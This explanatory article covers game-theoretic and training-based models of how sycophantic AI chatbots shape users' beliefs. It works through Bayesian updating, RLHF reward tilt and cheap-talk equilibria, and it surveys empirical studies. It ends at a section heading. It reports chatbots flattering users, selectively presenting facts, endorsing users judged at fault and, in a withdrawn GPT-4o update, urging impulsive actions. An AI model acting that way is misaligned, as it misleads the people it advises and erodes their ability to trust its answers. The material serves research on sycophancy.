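# Game-theoretic models of belief formation in conversations with AI systems

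## A conversation as a game: beliefs, messages and approval

Game-theoretic models of conversation with AI systems describe how a person's beliefs change when she consults a chatbot trained partly on whether people liked its answers. The models treat the person (the user) and the AI model that answers her (the system) as two players. Each player's choices depend on the information it has and on how the other can be expected to act. Researchers use the models to work out what the user ends up believing and how often she is right. Economists developed most of the mathematics from the 1970s onwards to study job applicants, expert advisers and prosecutors, and they and cognitive scientists have recently applied it to AI.

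Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has doubts about the flu shot. That day's news reports that a new study has found no link between vaccines and autism, and that a child has had a severe allergic reaction after this year's shot. Both reports are true, and the chatbot mentions one of them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) introduces its model with an exchange much like this one, which contains nearly all the elements used in the other models.

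The state is the fact the user is uncertain about, here whether the vaccine is safe. Her prior is the probability she gives to the vaccine being safe before the chatbot answers, and her posterior is the probability she gives afterwards. The chatbot's answer is a message, and so is her opening remark, because it reveals which way she leans.

Bayes' rule fixes how far a message should move her. It is simplest in odds, that is, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

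odds after the message = odds before the message × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this message if the claim is true, divided by the probability if it is false. If the user thinks the vaccine is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, her prior odds on "safe" are 1 to 1. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, the probability of a reassuring news item is 3/5 if the vaccine is safe and 2/5 if it is dangerous. The ratio is 1.5, so her odds become 1.5 to 1, and her belief that the vaccine is safe rises from 50% to 1.5/2.5, or 60%. A second reassuring item would raise it to 69%, while an alarming one instead would return it to 50%.

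The figure of 1.5 is right only if the system picked between the two items without regard to what she had said. The game models how the system picks between them.

### Strategies, payoffs and approval

A strategy is a rule for what a player does in each situation it can face. For example, the system could mention one of the two items at random, or mention whichever item fits the opinion the user has just voiced. A payoff is a number that ranks outcomes for a player. The user's payoff is usually higher when her decision fits the state, meaning that she gets the shot if it is safe and declines it if it is not. The system's payoff rises with approval, which is any response from the user that training or the provider rewards, such as giving a high rating, choosing one answer over another, or coming back the next day.

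An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no player gains by changing strategy alone and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The rule does not apply after a message that had no chance of being sent, because it would then divide zero by zero. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a very small example. A sender sees which of two equally likely states holds and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. Both earn 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise. If the sender names the state and the receiver believes it, both earn 1 every time, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If the sender's words have no connection with the state and the receiver ignores them, both earn 1/2 on average, and again neither can gain alone. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the theory does not always give a single prediction.

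If the sender's payoff instead comes from agreeing with what the receiver already believes, reporting the true state is no longer an equilibrium. When the truth contradicts the receiver's belief, the sender does better by denying it, and a receiver who realizes this ignores the sender's messages.

Approval enters a real system through training on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices, so that it can score any new answer by predicting how much people would like it. They then adjust the chatbot to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version. Truth affects the score only to the extent that the people comparing answers notice it and care about it. Users also tend to respond well to answers they find agreeable, as Chandra and colleagues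 note, so the score can favour agreement for its own sake. The system's payoff in the game summarises what training has selected for, and does not imply that the system wants anything.

### What counts as sycophancy

In these models, sycophancy means that the system's answers lean towards what the user believes or wants to hear more than the evidence warrants. A user who mentions that she fainted after last year's shot has given the system evidence, and an answer that takes it into account is not sycophantic. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, similarly define factual sycophancy as giving the user's assertion more weight than the evidence for it justifies, judged by the support available when the system answered and not by how the facts turn out.

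Other people use the word "sycophancy" differently. The dictionary entries that *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects mostly describe insincere or servile flattery, often of the powerful and for personal gain. AI researchers have largely dropped the motive and widened the range of behaviour the word covers. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether the answer accommodates the user's position or the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Forty-four of the papers covered systems that openly contradict a correct answer to side with a user's error, and one covered implicit deference to the user's competence.

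Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Nearly all (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they agreed poorly on which behaviours count as sycophantic. Siding with the user's position scored about the same whether the system did it openly (1.13) or through selection and framing (1.20). Open flattery and validation of the person scored 1.15, while the same deference through tone or softened feedback scored 0.14, close to neutral. Benchmarks also measure different behaviours. SycEval, which measures giving in to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT, which measures things like validation and acceptance of the user's framing, ranks it as the least. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) instead draws the boundary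 where accommodating the user compromises an answer's epistemic integrity, and grades cases partly by how much is lost.

The game-theoretic models formalise one part of sycophancy, a tilt in what the system claims or in which facts it selects. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the sycophantic strategy is to send whichever message most raises the user's belief in the opinion she has just voiced. The model leaves out warmth of tone. This simplification has some experimental support. Ye and colleagues report that when Rathje and colleagues (2025) separated validating language from one-sided facts, the language mainly increased people's enjoyment of the chatbot, while the facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. To hold tone fixed, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, gave their sycophantic, neutral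 and challenging chatbots identical instructions on tone and style and varied only how each responded to the user's views.

Whether the tilt comes from a pull towards approval is less settled than the game-theoretic models suggest. In the expert survey, 88.7% agreed that training on human preferences is its main cause. Shapira and colleagues tested one implication of that view by telling four frontier models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private factual grader would. The answers shifted towards the user's mistaken claim by a similar amount in both cases. The researchers conclude that the models give too much weight to claims in the prompt generally, including the user's. Training on approval could still be the cause, since a habit it instilled could persist where there is no approval to win. While the cause remains unsettled, the approval payoff is an assumption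 about where the tilt comes from, but what the user comes to believe depends on the tilt, whatever its origin.

### What counts as polarisation

Polarisation here means a widening gap between the beliefs or choices of people who began on opposite sides. It is one of several definitions in use: Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Polarization*, distinguish nine phenomena that the word can refer to. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measure this kind of gap by asking participants which way they are leaning on a decision, letting some consult a chatbot, and comparing the final choices of those who initially leaned each way.

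One user can become more extreme, and users can become more confident or more mistaken, without any polarisation. Suppose one user is 60% sure that the vaccine is safe and another is 40% sure. If they move to 80% and 20%, they have polarised, and the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 60. If they move to 80% and 60%, the first user has become more extreme but the gap is still 20 points. If both move to 90%, each is more confident and there is no gap. In that last case, both are also badly wrong if the vaccine is dangerous.

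People can become more confident while their disagreement shrinks. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants who consulted the ordinary chatbot became more confident in their decisions and, on tasks with a correct answer, more accurate, while the choices of the two camps moved closer together. Chandra and colleagues describe the beliefs of their simulated users as polarising, but these users all start with the same belief, at 50%, and diverge through chance and through what each happens to say early on.

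### Naive and informed users

A naive user applies Bayes' rule correctly but uses the wrong likelihood ratio, because she mistakenly assumes the system is impartial. An informed user knows that the system may be sycophantic and allows for this when she updates.

The flu example shows the size of the mistake. As before, each of the two news items is alarming with probability 3/5 if the vaccine is dangerous and 2/5 if it is safe. The user has voiced doubt, and the system never lies but mentions an alarming item whenever it has one, so she will hear something reassuring only if both items are reassuring. A naive user assumes the system picks at random which item to mention. For simplicity, the informed user knows the system's rule exactly.

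| Message she hears | Chance if dangerous | Chance if safe | Naive belief in "dangerous" | Informed belief in "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 84% | 64% | 60% | 57% |
| Reassuring | 16% | 36% | 40% | 31% |

The informed user discounts an alarming item because she partly expected it, and learns more from a reassuring one because the system sends it only when it has nothing alarming to send. On average, her belief stays at 50%, while the naive user's belief in whatever she was worried about rises to about 55%, even though the system has told her nothing false. If the system also invented an alarming headline when it had none, the message would be equally likely in either state, and an informed user's belief would not change at all.

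She can be misled even though she knows the rule. When the vaccine is safe, she hears the alarming item 64% of the time, and each time her belief shifts slightly toward the vaccine being unsafe.

The naive user also appears in other models, described differently. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), she is trying to discover a pattern in the world, but the system gives her examples drawn from her own hypothesis instead of from the process she is studying. She treats each example as independent evidence. The resulting distortion comes entirely from how the examples are sampled and would arise even if she had no confirmation bias.

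Informed users vary in how much they know. In an equilibrium, the user is right about the system's strategy, which is a strong assumption about someone who has just started a conversation. The informed user in Chandra and colleagues' model knows less. She starts by treating every rate of sycophancy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and learns about the rate and the vaccine together. The system still chooses messages as though she were naive, so the two need not be in equilibrium. A naive user facing a sycophantic system is even further from equilibrium, because she is wrong about the system's strategy. Results about her describe how her beliefs change over the conversation, which an equilibrium argument would not show.

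### Three questions that sort the models

In the flu example, the system has seen news that the user has not, while the user privately knows how firm her doubt is and whether she wants correction or reassurance. Game theorists call a player's private knowledge its type. In models of advice, the system usually holds the private knowledge, but signalling models can also be used to study what a user's words and choices reveal about her. In signalling proper, as Garrido-Merchán describes it, a message carries a cost that differs between types, and this cost makes the message believable. In cheap talk, messages are costless and non-binding.

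It also matters whether the sender can commit to a rule. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender fixes a rule for what to reveal before seeing the state, and the receiver knows the rule. In cheap talk, the sender decides what to say after seeing the state. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that chatbots fit the cheap-talk model because they usually answer after seeing the relevant input and cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders could verify. However, a developer normally fixes a model's weights before the conversation starts, and Garrido-Merchán lists frozen weights among the machine-learning counterparts of a credible commitment. But Bayesian persuasion also requires the user to know the rule, and few users could state the rule a chatbot uses to select its facts.

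The outcome also depends on whether the parties interact repeatedly. A single exchange ends when the user arrives at her 60%. In a long conversation, that 60% affects what she says next, which in turn affects which message a sycophantic system picks. This loop can become a delusional spiral, in which her confidence in a false belief keeps rising. Repetition can also help her, because it gives her a record to judge the system by and gives its provider a reputation to lose.

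## How training on approval rewards agreement

In game-theoretic models, the AI system gets a payoff from user approval, and most of these models assume that users approve of agreement. Neither assumption is obvious, since a language model may have no wish to please anyone and people who ask for advice often want the truth. The first argument for the approval payoff is mathematical, because reward training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the trained system.

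### The arithmetic of reward training

Once developers have a reward model that scores answers, they look for a version of the chatbot that earns high scores while staying close to the version they started from. For a given prompt, write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) for the probability that the new model gives it, and r(y) for the answer's reward. Training aims to choose π so as to maximise

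average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model has drifted. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers the new model gives, and it equals zero only if the two models behave identically. The number β sets the price of drifting. The solution is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, call the solution π* and use it to rewrite r(y) in the objective, which becomes β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on π. The second part is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

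Suppose a user says she thinks the flu shot is dangerous, and the starting model is equally likely to agree with her or to correct her. The agreeing answer has a reward 0.5 higher, and β is 0.25. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, so the new model agrees 88% of the time. In general,

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(reward gap / β)

The equation has the same form as Bayes' rule in odds. The likelihood ratio has given way to a factor that depends on how much people like agreement, whether or not the evidence supports it. With the reward gap still at 0.5, the result depends on β and on how often the model agreed to begin with:

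| Agreement before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 10% | 15% | 23% | 45% |
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 7% |

A reward gap of 0.5 reflects a mild preference for agreement. Reward models usually assume that raters choose the first of two answers with probability 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), a rule known as the Bradley–Terry model, so a gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. At β = 1, a model that agreed 50% of the time before training ends up agreeing 62% of the time, the same rate at which raters prefer agreement. At smaller values of β it agrees more often than that, reaching 88% at β = 0.25.

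### When training makes agreement more common

In practice, the reward model scores many possible answers of each kind, and some corrections are much better than others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the conditions under which training increases agreement in this more general case. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the training just described, and their β is the reciprocal of the one used here.) They consider prompts that convey a false belief, and define a model's sycophancy as the average probability that it endorses the belief. For a single prompt, they show that

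change in probability of agreeing = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z

where p is the starting model's probability of agreeing, M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost always corrects the error, so training has little agreement to amplify.

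If β is large, training changes the model only slightly, shifting it toward whichever kind of answer, agreeing or correcting, has the higher average reward. If β is small, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the tenth, a charming one, has a reward of 2. Agreeing answers average only 0.2, so light training makes agreement rarer. But at β = 0.25, M₁ is about 299 and M₀ about 7.4, so a model that agreed half the time before training agrees about 98% of the time afterward, nearly always by giving the charming answer.

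The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show that, if the reward model can fit raters' choices exactly, agreement has the higher average reward when the log-odds of raters choosing it are positive on average. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60% of the time against each of nine ordinary corrections and 1% of the time against a tenth, excellent one. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so corrections earn the higher reward on average.

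The preference they describe is for whatever view the prompt conveys, so a reward model trained on data from both sides of a dispute can still learn to reward agreement with each. This is more worrying for polarisation than a reward that favours one side, because a one-sided reward would push both sides in the same direction.

The same researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and, for each question, instructed a chatbot to write 64 answers agreeing with the belief and 64 correcting it. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had the chatbot draw several answers to each prompt and return the one with the highest score. As the number of answers drawn increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement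 and fell on the rest, which were the majority. The same reward model can therefore make a system more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others. Because the chatbot was told whether to agree or correct, the 30–40% figure measures the reward models' preferences, not how often a deployed system agrees with errors.

Under their formula, the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement is to subtract β × log(M₁/M₀) from the reward of every agreeing answer whenever that number is positive. In the flu example it is 0.5, the whole gap. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, which is hard when an answer agrees by presenting facts selectively.

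### Whether people reward agreement

Much of the evidence that raters favour agreement goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic, and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a model to predict raters' choices from those labels. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, roughly matching the accuracy of a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Other things equal, raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views, and this was consistently one of the most predictive features. However, no feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6%, and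 raters also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers optimised answers against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

An answer that matches the user's views may be right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority label of three of the paper's authors on 92% of 299 test items. The paper applied it to HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers choose as if they had written the request; to Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models; and to Community Alignment, which samples annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The last three columns below give the share of comparisons in which people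 preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
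| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the general claim that raters teach models to flatter. Much of the raters' preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred less agreeable answers to invalid moral claims. But Chatbot Arena voters preferred agreement most strongly on such claims. The preference clearly depends on the rating task and the raters, so modelers should specify whose approval they are modeling.

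The small gaps could still have a large effect on the trained system. When two answers in HH-RLHF differ in agreeableness, raters prefer the more agreeable one 59% of the time. If the answers differed in no other way, a model that started out agreeing 50% of the time and trained with β = 0.25 would end up agreeing about 80% of the time. For Community Alignment, a 52% preference would lead to 60% agreement. Real answers differ in many other ways, so these figures only indicate how much training can magnify a weak preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the data, but they point out that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement in general earns reward.

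Annotators are usually judging someone else's conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied people seeking advice about their own conduct. The 11 chatbots they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The chatbots also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

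They then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which forum readers had judged one person at fault, imagined themselves as that person, and saw an answer that either endorsed the behaviour or agreed with the readers. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past over eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Participants who got sycophantic answers rated themselves 62% more in the right in the imagined conflicts and 25% more in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 10% respectively. In both experiments, they still rated the answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again.

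The experiment with imagined conflicts compared endorsement with an answer that told people they were wrong, so it could not separate liking for endorsement from dislike of criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral chatbot in their studies for this reason. In one study, 500 people had short conversations about a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Still, nearly half chose one of the other two, and in at least one other experiment users did not want a more sycophantic model.

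To test whether a preference formed in a few minutes fades with experience, Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations each, on topics in which the user was considering or had taken a questionable step, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that uncritical support could do harm. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than the neutral one throughout, and felt increasingly understood by it. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, but it suggests that users can keep approving of a system while something else in their lives gets a little worse, a loss that a payoff based on approval would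 not include.

### Who the player is

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

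The tilt formula shows how changing the mix of rewards can increase agreement. Suppose the main reward scores correction 0.3 higher than agreement, the thumbs ratings score agreement 0.5 higher than correction, β is 0.25, and the starting model agrees half the time. The model agrees 23% of the time after training on the main reward alone, but 60% after training on an equal mix of the two, even though the main reward itself is unchanged. OpenAI has not published a test that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings, and the update changed several other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations.

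The release decision also depended on approval. OpenAI writes that it had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process, that some of its expert testers felt something was slightly off, and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. It followed the users' response and released the update. In its first post on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

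The "system" in the game-theoretic models could stand for the trained AI model, the training process or the provider, and each fits a different part of the explanation of how training on approval rewards agreement.

The trained model sends the messages during a conversation. Its strategy is the probability π(y) that it gives each answer to each prompt, which its developers have usually fixed beforehand. The tilt formula does not require the model to work out what would earn approval and then act on the result. If a user becomes suspicious and stops rewarding agreement, a model with fixed weights can respond only in ways its training has built in.

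The optimising happens in training, which raises the probability of highly rewarded answers. If approval shifts towards correction, the next round of training will make corrections more likely. As long as developers keep collecting new ratings, successive versions of a model could therefore reach an equilibrium in which users discount the system's agreement and its answers adjust to this. There is little reason to expect such an equilibrium to develop within a single conversation.

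Providers choose which ratings to collect, how to weight them, and whether to release the resulting model. They care about approval because it keeps people using the product, but they have other concerns too. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a model that its test users liked. Providers can also build in a preference for agreement without asking any users. Many now use a second AI model to judge answers against written criteria, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what happens when those criteria describe attractive social values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They had Claude Opus write the criteria, and those for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on criteria emphasising such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria emphasised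 the opposite. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they were likely to favour sycophancy, whereas randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. The result therefore shows that criteria based on attractive values can increase sycophancy, but not how often they do.

The system acts "as if" it wanted approval in a limited sense. The tilt formula gives the probabilities an agent would choose if it valued reward and disliked departing from its earlier behaviour. A modeller can predict the system's answers by treating it as such an agent, on prompts like those used in training and to the extent that training has come close to the optimum.

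The same reasoning does not cover situations that training never rewarded or penalised. An agent that wanted approval would change its behaviour when no approval was available, but a habit of agreeing could persist. It is therefore fairly safe to use the approval payoff to describe a system's tendency to agree, but using it to predict how the system would respond to a new rule or audience requires evidence that the system responds to incentives as an agent that wanted approval would.

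### Agreement as a response to what the user says

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad favour the explanation that a system agrees with a user's mistake because it gives her statement too much weight as information. Language models routinely revise their answers based on what a prompt contains, and the tendency that leads them to accept a reliable textbook's claims can also lead them to accept a user's mistake. The most direct evidence against the explanation that the system is trying to please her is their test with a private grader, in which hiding the answer from the user made little difference. They checked separately that the models understood who would see the answer and could use that fact when it was relevant.

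They also varied who made the false claim. The four models followed it much more often when the prompt attributed it to an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it came from the user, and the higher the source's stated accuracy, the more often they followed it. When the user and an apparently reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. If their main tendency were to please the user, they should have sided with the user instead. But the user still had some influence, since the models followed her unsupported claim more often than the same claim from a neutral third party.

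The model that resisted users more also resisted good information more. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the figures were 27% and 98%. For half of the questions in this comparison, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so Opus 5's resistance left some of its errors uncorrected. Instructions not to be sycophantic made the models less likely to adopt suggestions from both users and reliable sources.

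The researchers looked for a common mechanism in two smaller open models. In each, they identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, whose removal should reduce agreement with users' errors. Setting those weights to zero did reduce it and left general abilities mostly intact, but it also made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original search with fresh examples. The two behaviours therefore depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

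If the excess weight comes from training on approval, both accounts are right, since one explains the origin of the behaviour and the other explains how it works. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found that a model was more sycophantic after reward training than before. This is consistent with a role for training, but it does not show whether the model had become more inclined to please users or more inclined to believe them.

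A system may agree with a user because it gives her belief too much weight or because it aims for her approval. Distinguishing these causes requires cases where what she believes differs from what she wants to hear. For example, a user who has found a lump may be convinced that it is cancer but hope that it isn't. A system that gives her belief too much weight will lean towards cancer, and one that aims for her approval will lean towards reassurance. Researchers could vary the belief and the hope separately, keeping the medical details fixed, to see which changes the answer. They could also repeat the test on the same model before and after preference training.

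Some existing results come close to this and are harder to explain as updating alone. Sharma and colleagues asked chatbots to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems. The comments were more positive when the user said she liked the text and more negative when she said she disliked it, even though her liking a solution is very weak evidence that it is correct. However, the models were from 2023, and Shapira, Cheng and Orgad did not find consistent evidence that biased feedback shares a mechanism with agreement on facts.

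Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 more recent models on messages whose claims called for some pushback. The models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages when the user seemed closed to disagreement, and with 14.0% when she seemed open to it. Raters in the preference data also favoured validating answers more strongly when the user seemed closed. Training on approval would produce this pattern, although a system might also treat a closed tone as a sign that the user knows what she is talking about. In the same study, adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before her message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. A system that only weighed evidence should have ignored the profile unless it contained evidence for the claim.

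The approval account and the updating account predict different responses to anxious users. If the system is rewarded for telling users what they want to hear, it will reassure them. If it simply follows what users say, it will confirm their fears. In the flu example, both accounts predict the same response, because the user's doubt about the vaccine could be either a belief that the system defers to or a wish to skip the shot that it indulges. Simulations in which the system echoes whatever the user has just said fit the updating account at least as well as the approval account.

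### Ratings given after the consequences

Developers can change what they reward. A rating given at the end of a conversation depends on how the user expects things to turn out, and the system has just influenced that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) proposes asking for the rating later, once the user knows how things turned out.

Liang and colleagues define two quantities. The foresight value is the benefit the user expects, given what she believes after the conversation. The hindsight value is the benefit predicted by a model of the world that the conversation could not influence. A system can increase the foresight value by making her more optimistic, but this raises the hindsight value only if it leads her to a better decision. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so the researchers simulate them. A language model plays the user, makes a decision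 based on the advice, and is told how it turned out before rating the conversation. The simulation can contain errors without rewarding the chatbot for misleading the user, as long as the simulated outcomes do not depend on what the chatbot claimed.

The main test was a simulated shop with three products. Only the chatbot could see every product's features. Buying nothing was worth 0 to the customer, and buying a product that didn't meet her requirement was worth −1. A suitable purchase was worth the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so at most 1. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three had it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told her that two of them did. One trained on hindsight ratings told her that none did, so she avoided a purchase worth −1.

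During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the customer's actual benefit fell below zero. During training on hindsight ratings, both increased. The researchers found the same contrast when the chatbot recommended restaurants and advised on courses. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, provided the ratings used in training, so these results depend on how well it imitates people's satisfaction and regret. Liang and colleagues also ran a study with human participants, who made better choices and were more satisfied when they used the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings.

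Hindsight ratings keep approval in the system's payoff, but the user learns something about the state before she rates the system, so agreement that leads to a bad purchase lowers her approval. The approach works best where consequences arrive soon and are easy to recognise, as when a television turns out to have the wrong resolution. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, participants were deciding whether to apologise to someone. Those told they had done nothing wrong might never find out how the other person would have taken an apology, and a simulator would have to guess.

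## Cheap talk: what an adviser who wants to please can still convey

Until a user sees the consequences of a decision, she can rely only on the system's words, and she may know that training on approval has shaped them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an adviser can convey when its interests differ from the listener's, messages don't themselves affect either party's payoff, and the listener knows all this. Economists call this the Crawford–Sobel model, and much later work on cheap talk builds on it.

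Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much of her savings to put into a business plan. The state x is the share that would be best for her, and she initially considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The system knows x and sends her a message, and she then invests a share a. Her loss is (a − x)². The system's loss is (a − x − b)², so it does best when she invests b more than she should. This bias b might come from ratings by users who like to hear their plans praised.

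### Why honesty unravels

If she invested whatever share the system named, it would do best to name x + b. Once she noticed, she would subtract b. It would then do best to name x + 2b, she would subtract 2b, and so on. Messages that identify every state exactly cannot be an equilibrium, because the system would gain by sending the message for a slightly higher state.

Vaguer messages avoid this problem. If each message covers a range of states, the system cannot exaggerate slightly. It can only send the message for the next range up, which may lead her to invest more than is best even for the system.

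When she hears a range, she invests its midpoint, since every state in it is equally likely. At a cut-point t between two neighbouring ranges, the system must do equally well with either message, so the investment it favours there, t + b, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower range starts at t₁ and the upper one ends at t₂, this means that t + b = (t₁ + 2t + t₂)/4, which rearranges to

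length of each range = length of the range below it + 4b

The lengths of all N ranges must add up to 1, so the lowest has length (1 − 2N(N − 1)b)/N. That number is positive, and an equilibrium with N ranges exists, only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the system can convey at most three:

| Best share for her | Message | Share she invests |
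|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | "low" | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | "middling" | 0.300 |
| 0.467 to 1 | "high" | 0.733 |

If the best share is 0.4, the system would like her to invest 0.45. She invests 0.3 if it says "middling" and 0.733 if it says "high". Since 0.3 is closer to 0.45, the system has no reason to exaggerate. The ranges widen in the direction of the bias. "High" covers more than half the scale and "low" less than a seventh of it, so she learns much less from an encouraging answer than from a discouraging one.

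Her average loss is the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12, or 0.0159. With no information, she would invest half her savings and her average loss would be 0.0833, so the three vague messages remove about four-fifths of that loss. When b is 0.25 or more, the condition fails even for two ranges, and nothing the system says can inform her.

The coarseness hurts the system too. Its average loss is always b² more than hers, or 0.0184 here. If it could tell her the exact state and she believed it, its loss would be only 0.0025. Both would gain if the system could commit to honesty in advance, as Bayesian persuasion assumes a sender can. A naive user, who invests whatever share the system names, also loses only 0.0025, because the system has no reason to be vague with her and she always overinvests by just 0.05.

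No equilibrium has more than three ranges, but the theory does not predict that three will emerge. Two ranges also form an equilibrium, and so does meaningless talk that the user ignores. The general result covers many other payoffs and distributions of the state. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof and provides a correct version, but the theorem still holds.

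### When the tilt follows the user

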